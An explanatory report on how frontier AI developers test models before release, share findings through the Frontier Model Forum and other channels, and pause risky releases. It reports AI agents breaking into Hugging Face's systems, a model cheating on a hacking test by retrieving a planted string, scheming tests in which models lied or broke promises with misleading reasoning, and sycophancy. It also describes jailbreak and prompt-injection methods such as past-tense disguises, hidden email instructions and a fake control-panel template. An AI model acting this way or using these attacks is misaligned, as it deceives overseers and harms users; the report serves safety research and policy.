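# Sharing safety test findings and pausing high-risk AI releases

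## What developers test before a release, and the two proposals

Before a company releases a powerful AI model, it tests the model for dangerous abilities and tries to break the model's protections. One proposal is that developers should share what they find in these tests with each other. The other is that a developer should hold back a release when the risk looks too high. Companies and governments have discussed both proposals since 2023, and parts of both already exist in company policy and in law.

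The companies in question are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build models at or near the highest level of ability. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model or its protections to find failures before someone else does. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A safeguard is anything that lowers the risk from a model, such as refusal training, filters, access limits or security against theft.

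### From training to public release

Developers start testing while a model is still in training, using saved copies called snapshots. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, Anthropic ran automated tests for help with chemical and biological weapons on several snapshots and on a version without the usual harmlessness safeguards. It took the highest score as its estimate of what the model could do. Human red-teaming was slower and could not wait for the final version, so Anthropic gave the experts an earlier snapshot, not the version customers received. It used the automated scores to check that the two were about equally capable.

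The next gate comes before the developer's own staff start using the model. Internal use carries risks of its own, because a model that writes and runs code on company systems can damage them. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) before opening it to staff widely on 24 February 2026, something it had not done with any earlier model. OpenAI took a similar step with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass a set of alignment tests before internal use, and then went through a period of restricted use before staff could have it more broadly as a coding agent. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and safeguards.)

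At some point in this process, the developer has to judge how dangerous the model is. Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy that ties levels of dangerous ability to the safeguards they must have in place. The level at which stronger safeguards or a halt become necessary is called a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework has two. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, announced that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either build working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI did not tie its judgement to a fixed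 point in the schedule, and had already tightened its internal controls when it first thought Astra might reach Critical.

Developers decide for themselves whether to release a model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the leadership decides. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes the company's risk assessment.

Release can then come in stages. In a limited release, selected users get the model before the public does, or instead of it. Mythos Preview went only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work. OpenAI released Astra to the public but at first kept its most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers, and planned to widen access through a programme for defenders. In June 2026 Anthropic made a public and a limited release from a single set of model weights, the numbers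 set by training that make up a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use and which redirects cybersecurity requests to an older and weaker model, and Claude Mythos 5, which has those safeguards lifted and goes only to vetted partners. Anthropic repeated the arrangement with version 5.1 in September. A release is therefore a combination of a model, its safeguards and a list of who may use it, and a company can ship one combination while holding back another.

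Developers may never release some models. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies worry about releasing models they already have. At the other extreme, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall it, so the developer has to make every decision before the release.

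### Ability, behaviour and safeguards

Pre-release tests answer three different questions, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion about what a result means.

A test of ability measures what a model can do. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Because the model might have seen the answers to this public test in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Developers use such scores to judge how good the safeguards need to be, so a high score is not a failure.

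A test of behaviour measures what a model tends to do when it has the chance to misbehave. Some weeks before one such test of Astra, OpenAI agents working on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym had broken into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's testers then took the hardest problems in that benchmark, where a model proves success by retrieving a hidden string of text, and planted a second string in the system that ran the test. Trying to retrieve the planted string is cheating, even after repeated honest attempts have failed. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to retrieve it in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly 1.3% of the time. OpenAI later cautioned in the system card that the test covers two planted targets in unusually hard hacking tasks, and that a rate of zero there is limited evidence about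 anything else.

Safeguard tests measure whether protections hold under attack. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may come from how such tests are made. For the fixed jailbreak set in the system card, OpenAI used attacker models instructed to beat earlier GPT models, which puts those earlier models at a disadvantage. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to resist the attackers it was trained against. The fixed set also tests the model without the filters OpenAI adds in production, which catch some of what the model fails to block.

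Tests of ability and tests of safeguards need different versions of a model. To test ability, a developer wants the model's protections off, because a refusal could otherwise be mistaken for inability. To test safeguards, it wants the protections on, or at least the layer being tested. Anthropic's June card therefore switches between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by chapter and labels each result with the model tested.

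### What a test leaves behind

After the jailbreak test, OpenAI had a score, a method for using one model to attack another and grade the answers, and the test prompts themselves. Any prompt that still got through was a working attack, and there might in time be a fix for it, such as more training on similar prompts or a filter that recognises the pattern. "Sharing test findings" could mean sharing any of these, and people who use the phrase do not always say which they mean.

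The risk of sharing a safety finding depends on its type. A score gives a criminal almost nothing, while a working attack is as useful to a criminal as to a rival's safety team. The risk that spreading true information helps someone cause harm is called an information hazard. A test set that circulates can also end up in training data, which makes later scores on it less meaningful. For this reason, the security company Gray Swan publishes safety results for 78 model releases in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the test items private.

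Developers already share some safety findings without making them fully public. OpenAI wrote detailed scenarios of how someone might use a model to make a biological weapon, withheld them from the public as possible information hazards, and showed them to selected outsiders for comment. When Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, OpenAI reported them to the software's maintainers and had the model write reports and patches. The system card omits the product names because some users might not have installed the patches. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, so that one company could tell another how severe a jailbreak is before deciding whether to share the jailbreak itself.

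### Who else does the testing

Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test models they did not build. One of them, the security firm Irregular, ran Astra against 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, however, had watched Astra break into a hardened browser after 29 hours. That build turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra then adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. The two results do not contradict each other, because the targets and conditions differed, but someone who saw only one of them would have formed a rather different picture of the model from someone who saw both.

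Government institutes do similar testing, among them the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the US standards agency. Both had other names in December 2024, when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes three techniques: asking the model questions, giving it tasks to do with software tools, and having a scientist probe it by hand. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the release, but called them preliminary because their time and resources were limited. The British institute did not share its biological results.

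Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern (*FMF Information Sharing*). Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relayed a CNN report that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards organisation that would test advanced models before deployment.

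### Where the proposals came from

The sharing proposal came first, in voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from the US privacy group EPIC, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

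The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the eight commitments. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for every major public release of a model more powerful than those then on the market. They promised to "work toward information sharing" with each other and with governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to bypass safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for doing so. It would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to "work toward" something. The companies also promised to publish reports on their safety tests, but to include results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". None of the eight commitments required a company to hold back a model that did badly in the tests.

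That idea came in through the safety frameworks. The evaluation group METR proposed the concept in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, includes a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. It also repeats the 2023 wording about working toward information sharing. The document does not connect the two ideas, so a company that found a severe risk in its own model had no duty under the Seoul text to tell its competitors.

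### The two proposals in exact terms

Under the sharing proposal, a developer that finds something in testing relevant to the safety of other companies' models should tell those companies, in enough detail for them to act on it. Developers already share some findings in system cards, but because the cards are public, they are most likely to leave out the most sensitive findings. Versions of the proposal differ on which findings to share, whether governments and outside evaluators should also receive them, and whether sharing should be voluntary.

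The pause proposal calls for a developer to delay, withhold or withdraw a release when risk is too high, until stated conditions are met. To be practical, a pause needs a trigger, a scope, a condition for ending and someone to judge whether that condition is met. Astra's delay had all four. It was triggered by the prospect of a Critical rating and covered parts of development and release. It was to end once OpenAI judged that safeguards made severe harm sufficiently unlikely. In a coordinated pause, several developers hold back together under an agreement or a rule.

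Pausing a release is different from pausing training, though news coverage often confuses the two. OpenAI did both in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped certain training for two weeks while it secured its training systems. It then resumed smaller work under stricter controls but kept some larger runs on hold for longer, restarting a big one on 28 August. Pausing training does nothing about finished models already on sale. OpenAI delayed Astra's release to strengthen protections against criminals misusing the model and against the model taking unauthorised actions. Such a delay does little about what a model might do inside the company that built it.

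Company policies also treat halting deployment and halting development separately. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve frameworks and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Only six had both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither.

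The sharing and pause proposals connect when one company's finding gives another a reason to pause a release. Suppose OpenAI sends the method for its planted-string test to a developer a week before that developer's launch. The developer runs the test, and its own model fails half the time. Depending on its framework, the developer may have to delay the launch. If OpenAI had sent only Astra's score of zero, the developer would have learned nothing about its own model. A working jailbreak would be even quicker to test, since the developer could try it within minutes. If a filter blocked it by that afternoon, a pause might not be needed.

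A company can also share information by delaying a launch and giving the reason. Competitors then know where to look for similar problems. If the company gives no reason, they cannot tell whether the delay is due to a safety problem or an ordinary engineering one.

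## What one developer's findings can tell another

A warning from one developer helps another only if both companies' models have the flaw and the second company has not already found it. People who favour sharing think this happens often. They argue that many attacks work on several companies' models, and that every team of testers misses flaws that a different team might find. Without sharing, each developer also spends resources discovering flaws that a competitor already knows about.

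### What the gain depends on

Suppose developer B's model has 100 flaws and B's testers have a 0.5 chance of finding each one, so they miss about 50. Developer A's testers have a 0.6 chance of finding each flaw in A's model, independently of whether B's testers found it. If A's model has the same 100 flaws, A's testers will find about 30 of the 50 that B's testers missed. Once A shares these findings, about 20 flaws remain unknown to B, and its chance of missing any given flaw has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2.

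Now suppose only 30 of the 100 flaws affect both models. Of the 50 that B missed, about 15 are in A's model, and A finds nine of those. B still misses 41, so its chance of missing a flaw is 0.41. The general formula is:

B's chance of missing a flaw = (1 − b) × (1 − s × a)

Here a and b are the two teams' chances of finding a flaw, and s is the share of B's flaws that A's model also has.

The formula treats the two teams' results as independent, which they probably aren't in practice. If A and B run the same public benchmarks and try the same well-known jailbreaks, they will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, and B will already know most of what A sends. At worst, the 60 flaws A finds include all 50 that B found, and A has only ten new ones to report. This table gives B's chance of missing a flaw in each case, compared with 0.50 if nobody shares anything:

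| | Every flaw affects both models | 30% of flaws affect both models |
|---|---|---|
| The teams' results are independent | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| A finds everything B finds, plus a little more | 0.40 | 0.47 |

B therefore gains most from a partner whose model resembles its own but whose testers work differently. Such partners may be rare, since companies that build models in similar ways may well test them in similar ways. The numbers here are invented, and real flaws differ in how much harm they could do, but researchers have measured something close to s.

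### How often attacks transfer

An attack transfers if it was made for one model and also works on another. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues tuned strings of nonsense text against open-weight models and found that the same strings also worked on commercial chatbots. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, measured transfer between much newer models.

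An indirect prompt injection is an attack similar to a jailbreak, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read while working for a user, such as an email, a web page or a code file. Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition in such attacks with several developers and the British and American testing institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from nine developers, without knowing which model they were attacking. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model did something harmful and left no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, a marketing email contained hidden instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

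To measure transfer, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. How often an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where they worked 1% to 5% of the time. Attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5, though they worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models.

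Even the 44% figure understates how often attacks transfer, because many attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally succeeded against. A failed transfer can therefore be due to chance rather than a difference between the models. However, participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which probably inflated the transfer rates. The sample was also small, at 44 attacks.

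These rates can't be put straight into the formula as s, because the direction of sharing matters. If Anthropic sent its 44 attacks to the developer of a weak model, most would work there. But they would cover only a small part of that model's problems, since most of the attacks that break it fail against Opus, and Anthropic would have no reason to notice them. If Anthropic were the recipient, its competitors might well have come across the attacks that break Opus, since most of those also work on other models. But Anthropic would have to sort through a great many attacks that fail against Opus to find the few that work.

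Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on strong models transfer so well because an attack that overcomes strong safety training exploits a deeper weakness in how models follow instructions. In a compatible result, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak's transfer depends on how strong it is against the first model and how similar the two models' internal representations of text are. Training the first model on the second one's answers to harmless prompts also increased transfer. This suggests that developers who train on each other's outputs are especially likely to share flaws, and so have more to gain from each other's warnings.

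The competition also turned up an attack template that worked on nine of the 13 models. Participants who used it told the model that it was inside a simulation and offered it a fake control panel. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical versions, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios. If one developer had found this template and trained its own model to resist it without telling the others, the other models would have stayed vulnerable.

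Gray Swan restricted who received the attacks. Each participating developer got those that had targeted its own models, plus those on open-weight models. Only the British and American institutes got the full set. The public got 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. This limits the information hazard, but Anthropic's competitors did not receive the 44 attacks on Opus, which were the most likely to work on their own models. However, Gray Swan offered to run the full set on request, so a developer could learn how badly its model did without seeing the attacks.

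A shared competition also spreads the cost of finding vulnerabilities. The prizes in this one totaled $40,000 for all 13 models. According to the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has held the competition repeatedly in 2026. The report also describes a three-week bug bounty that Reflection and other frontier developers are jointly sponsoring, which pays people to report successful attacks on finished agent products.

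More recent results from Gray Swan compare developers but don't measure whether attacks transfer between models. In a November 2026 competition, break rates per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In a separate test of jailbreaks seeking help with biological weapons, single attempts broke Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time. Google can learn from this that its safeguards failed about twice as often as OpenAI's on the same test, but not which attacks succeeded or whether those that broke OpenAI's model would also break its own.

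### The 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It reached Claude through a public API, which lets software send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests.

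OpenAI began by testing whether models keep to a developer's standing instructions when a user pushes against them. In one test, the instructions contained a secret password and the user tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. In another, a user tried over several turns to talk the model out of an instruction, and the Claude models did slightly better than o3. OpenAI's red-teamers had found these conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models, and the testers replayed them to Claude word for word. Claude may therefore have scored well only because the attacks transferred poorly, and attacks designed for Claude might have worked much better.

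To test jailbreaks, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. The most effective disguise against Claude was to put the question in the past tense, so that a request for effective ways to promote racism became a question about what had worked historically. The same trick worked even more consistently on OpenAI's own GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted it, but failed on requests that were encoded or written in less common languages.

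The clearest difference came from a test in which the model acted as a maths tutor and had to guide the student without giving away the answer. o3 and Sonnet 4 performed best, and both resisted most attempts, but they failed on different ones. o3 was more likely to give in when the user cited an authority or a good cause, such as a programme director or a blind student who needed help. Sonnet 4 resisted those appeals but was more likely to accept a user's claim that the tutoring rules had just changed. A list of the prompts that worked on o3 would have been a poor guide to Sonnet 4's weaknesses, although the two models looked about equally good overall. In the formula, s can be low even when two models have similar scores. One prompt, in which the user calmly claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching, worked on every model but one.

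OpenAI also tested how often the models made up facts when they could not look anything up. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. On questions about real people, o3 refused far less and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made up more facts. On short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. These results reflect different choices about when to answer more than a flaw that one company missed.

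The last group of tests looked for scheming, which here meant taking a forbidden action or lying about it afterwards. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research built 13 staged tasks, and OpenAI ran each one 100 times. In one task, an agent could get a powerful tool only by promising not to use it, and then had a strong reason to break the promise. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming overall, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models. But the models' written reasoning differed. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote this down openly, while Opus 4 tended to avoid words connected with lying even when it was misleading someone. A developer used to catching deception by reading reasoning like o3's might miss it in a model that writes like Opus 4.

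Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and oversight, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, says Anthropic found no extreme misalignment in any model. It found that o3 behaved better than its own Opus 4 on most measures, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more worrying than comparable Claude models, particularly in their willingness to help with harmful requests. Sycophancy was a problem for both companies' models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing*.

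Anthropic's tests seem mostly to have confirmed OpenAI's existing view of its own models. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its research priorities, and that many of Anthropic's tests were close to its own. Its report does not name a serious flaw in an OpenAI model that the company first heard about from Anthropic. The calculation predicts this result for two teams with similar methods. The result is weak evidence against sharing in general, because the exercise was a pilot on models that both companies had already tested and released. OpenAI did value Anthropic's more unusual tests, including those on whistleblowing and what Anthropic called "bizarre behavior", because they covered situations that OpenAI did not usually examine.

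OpenAI learned more about its own tests. Its automated grader had given the Claude models slightly lower jailbreak scores than o3 and o4-mini, but staff read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. In one test prompt, a landlord wanted to keep out families and disabled people while appearing to obey the law. The grader passed Sonnet 4 for refusing outright but failed Opus 4 for explaining how to screen tenants lawfully. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. A company that tests only its own models could easily miss such a problem because it would never see how its grader handles another company's style of answer.

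OpenAI warned readers against treating the results as a ranking, and the details of the tests support the warning. Several tests favoured Claude because OpenAI had developed them by attacking its own models. The grading errors favoured OpenAI. In the tutor test, OpenAI left out the separate developer message that its models accept, because Claude had no equivalent. This made OpenAI's models look worse than they would be in normal use. With the message included, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Some models also recognised that they were being tested, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret. Nobody knows how large these effects were, so the comparison can't be corrected for them.

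The findings also came too late to affect the release of any model in the study, though they could still guide later training. The two companies published them on 27 August 2025, after OpenAI had launched GPT-5.

### The 2026 agreement

In 2026, the two companies discussed making such tests a legal commitment. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks in September. According to a Chinese summary of the article, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a binding agreement earlier in the year to run a series of tests on each other's models, looking for weaknesses and possible dangers. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and each would promise not to keep the other's data.

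OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have signed the deal. The Information reported in its headline only that they were nearing one, and the only account of how the talks ended is second-hand. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relayed a report from The AI Daily Brief that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

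Ehsan discusses two obstacles, though neither is a confirmed reason for the collapse. One is distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. A tester who can send a rival's model thousands of questions can collect the outputs needed to do this. The finding by Angell and colleagues adds to the worry, since they used a model's harmless answers to build a stand-in for developing better attacks against the original. A promise not to keep the data addresses this only if the other side can trust it.

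The other obstacle is liability. If a rival warns a company about a flaw and the company releases the model anyway, there is a written record that it knew about the risk. Elon Musk, who proposed something similar at a conference, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". This could benefit safety by giving the company a stronger reason to fix the flaw or delay the release, but its lawyers may prefer that it never receives the warning.

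Some cooperation may still come out of this. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (mid-September 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on steps to address safety problems.

Even if the companies had signed the agreement, it would have done little to help them decide whether to release a new model. It covered only models already on sale, as the 2025 exercise had. Anthropic could have told OpenAI about a flaw in a current model, and OpenAI could have checked whether the next model had inherited it, but OpenAI would have had to find any new flaws itself. For a competitor's tests to catch new flaws before launch, either the competitor would need access to the unreleased model, which carries more commercial and legal risk, or OpenAI would need to receive the tests and run them in-house.

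## How findings are shared today and what limits it

OpenAI and Anthropic exchange some findings through the Frontier Model Forum, though they seem to have dropped their plan for binding tests of each other's models. A March 2025 agreement lets the Forum's members warn each other about certain dangers they discover. Each company decides what to pass on, and the agreement does not give any member access to a rival's models.

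### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Since its launch in July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum has had a mandate to set up secure channels for sharing safety information between companies, governments and others. In the year before its members signed an information-sharing agreement, its staff worked with the members' technical experts and lawyers to settle what the companies could exchange and what legal protection they needed. The staff also tried out briefings on work that members had published, including OpenAI's reports on malicious users and several jailbreaks from Anthropic, and alerted researchers at the other companies to this work. All the members had signed by 28 March 2025, when the Forum published *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In May 2026 the companies taking part were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according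 to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

A finding has to fit one of three categories. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak or data poisoning (slipping harmful examples into its training data). Threats are attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission, and a company might share what it knows about who is behind them and how they work. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, conducting cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

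The Forum deliberately kept the categories narrow, arguing that this brings together the teams working on these risks, while an open-ended scheme would give them too much information they can't use. But the categories leave out much of what OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2025, such as sycophancy and made-up facts. It is also unclear where a finding about a model's own tendencies belongs. All the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities involve an attacker, and its examples of capabilities concern what a model can do. A developer that found its model cheating on tests when nobody was attacking it could probably call this a "weakness", but the Forum does not mention such cases.

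Members may use what they receive only for nine safety and security purposes. A company may use a rival's finding to detect attackers, look for holes in its own systems, monitor for misuse, improve its safeguards and prepare for incidents. It may also use it to design safety tests, do safety research, write internal safety policies and train its models to close known safety gaps. These limits matter most for dangerous abilities, because a detailed account of how a model learned to write cyberattacks could help a competitor build a more capable model.

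None of the nine purposes mentions deciding whether to release a model. A warning can still affect that decision if the recipient turns it into a test and the recipient's own model does badly on it.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had confidentially exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security flaws, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, requests in fields such as biology that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May, the Forum credited the first year of sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

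The Forum's two reports give very little evidence that the agreement works. The Forum does not report how many findings members exchanged or how long fixes took, and it does not name any flaw that one member fixed because of another's warning. It also does not mention any outside check. It could have written the same reports whether the six companies were trading hundreds of jailbreaks a month or a few files a year.

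Some of this secrecy makes sense, since details of a flaw could help an attacker, but a yearly count or the typical time between a warning and a fix would not. The members also have a reason to present the scheme favourably, because voluntary sharing that appears to work weakens the case for compulsory rules.

### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May brief, the Forum complains that people often confuse information sharing with incident reporting and incident response. In incident reporting, a developer formally notifies a public authority that something has gone wrong. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it.

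| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously, ideally before any harm | After a defined event, usually by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who takes part | Developers, researchers and governments, in all directions | A developer notifies an authority | The developer's own teams, with outside help if needed |
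| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |
| Usual basis | Voluntary | A legal duty | The developer's own plans |

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped certain training and secured its systems, which was incident response. A formal notice to a regulator would be incident reporting. Telling Anthropic and Google how the agents got out, so that they could check their own test environments, would be information sharing.

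The distinction between required reporting and voluntary sharing matters most for near misses. The Forum wants authorities to require reports only of events that meet a precise threshold, and wants companies to discuss lesser warning signs through voluntary channels. A regulator that received every anomaly would struggle to pick out the serious ones, but if companies share near misses only with each other, the regulator cannot see a pattern forming.

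### One jailbreak, from discovery to a rival's fix

Suppose a red-teamer at developer A finds a way of framing a question that gets A's released model to help with one step in making a biological weapon. It works in 30 of her 50 attempts. The finding is a vulnerability and concerns biological weapons, so it falls within the agreement. A's lawyers check whether A must also report it to an authority. They conclude that sharing it is voluntary because A's own staff found it and nobody was harmed.

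A then has to decide when to send it. If A sends it immediately, five competitors will have a working attack on a product that A is still selling. If A waits until it has a fix, its own customers are safer, but the competitors' models stay exposed for longer. A could compromise by immediately warning the others that a serious biological jailbreak exists, then sending the prompts a few days later, once it has a filter in place.

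The package should include more than the prompt. Developer A sends 20 variants of the prompt, a description of what they have in common, the filters that were on during the test, and the rule it used to decide whether an attack succeeded. It leaves out how it trained its model to resist the attack, which might reveal something about its training methods.

Developer B receives the package and runs the prompts on two models. They work in 10 of 50 attempts on the model B is selling and in 25 of 50 on one it plans to launch in two weeks. B's engineers build a filter that afternoon. Over the next week they generate hundreds of similar prompts and train the new model to refuse them, which the agreement allows. They then test it on variants that A did not send, since a model can learn to refuse 20 known prompts and still accept the 21st. They also check that it still answers ordinary biology questions.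 B can launch on time if the new variants fail, but has to consider a delay if they still work.

A would benefit from hearing what B found. If B reported that the attack also worked on its models, A would learn which kinds of finding are worth sending. B might also have found a variant that gets past A's fix. The Forum does not mention any duty to reply in its public descriptions of the agreement.

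### System cards and reports from outsiders

A system card reaches far more people than a message through the Forum because anyone can read it, including developers outside the Forum, academics and regulators. But a developer usually publishes the card with the model, so competitors learn about a problem only after the model is on sale. The card also leaves out the prompts that competitors would need to test their own models. In the example, A might report in its next card that it had fixed a biological jailbreak found by red-teamers, but B could not use that report to test its own model.

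Cards and private messages therefore work best together. Cards let the public check whether a company tests for a given danger, and the company can share the test itself in a private message. Anyone who later sees the private evidence can also compare what the company knew with what it published in the card.

Outside researchers also find flaws, but they report them differently. In software security, researchers usually tell the maintainer privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. That works well when a flaw is in one product with one maintainer. But a jailbreak may work on many companies' models, as the fake control panel in the Gray Swan competition did on nine of 13 models. A researcher who reports it only to the company whose model she tested leaves the others exposed, and she may not know whom to contact at those companies.

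The first company could pass the report on through the Forum, but only to other members, and nothing the Forum has published requires it to do so. Reflection and other developers jointly sponsor a bug bounty, which offers a more direct route because several companies have agreed in advance to pay for attacks on their products.

Publishing findings after a set time works less well for jailbreaks than for software flaws. A maintainer can often correct the faulty line of code, but training a model to refuse an attack usually makes the attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. A jailbreak prompt that a researcher publishes after 90 days may therefore still work.

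### The planned standards body

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, announced on 15 September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal reported that he cited airlines as an example of competitors who help each other on safety, and that he saw no need for an exemption from competition law. OpenAI confirmed the same day that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

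Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to slow down and coordinate on testing and auditing. According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, the talks had begun before the essay appeared, so they were not a response to it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*,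 a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

The companies tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In late September 2026, they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The working group was still discussing candidates for chief executive and chair, and had not yet approached some of them.

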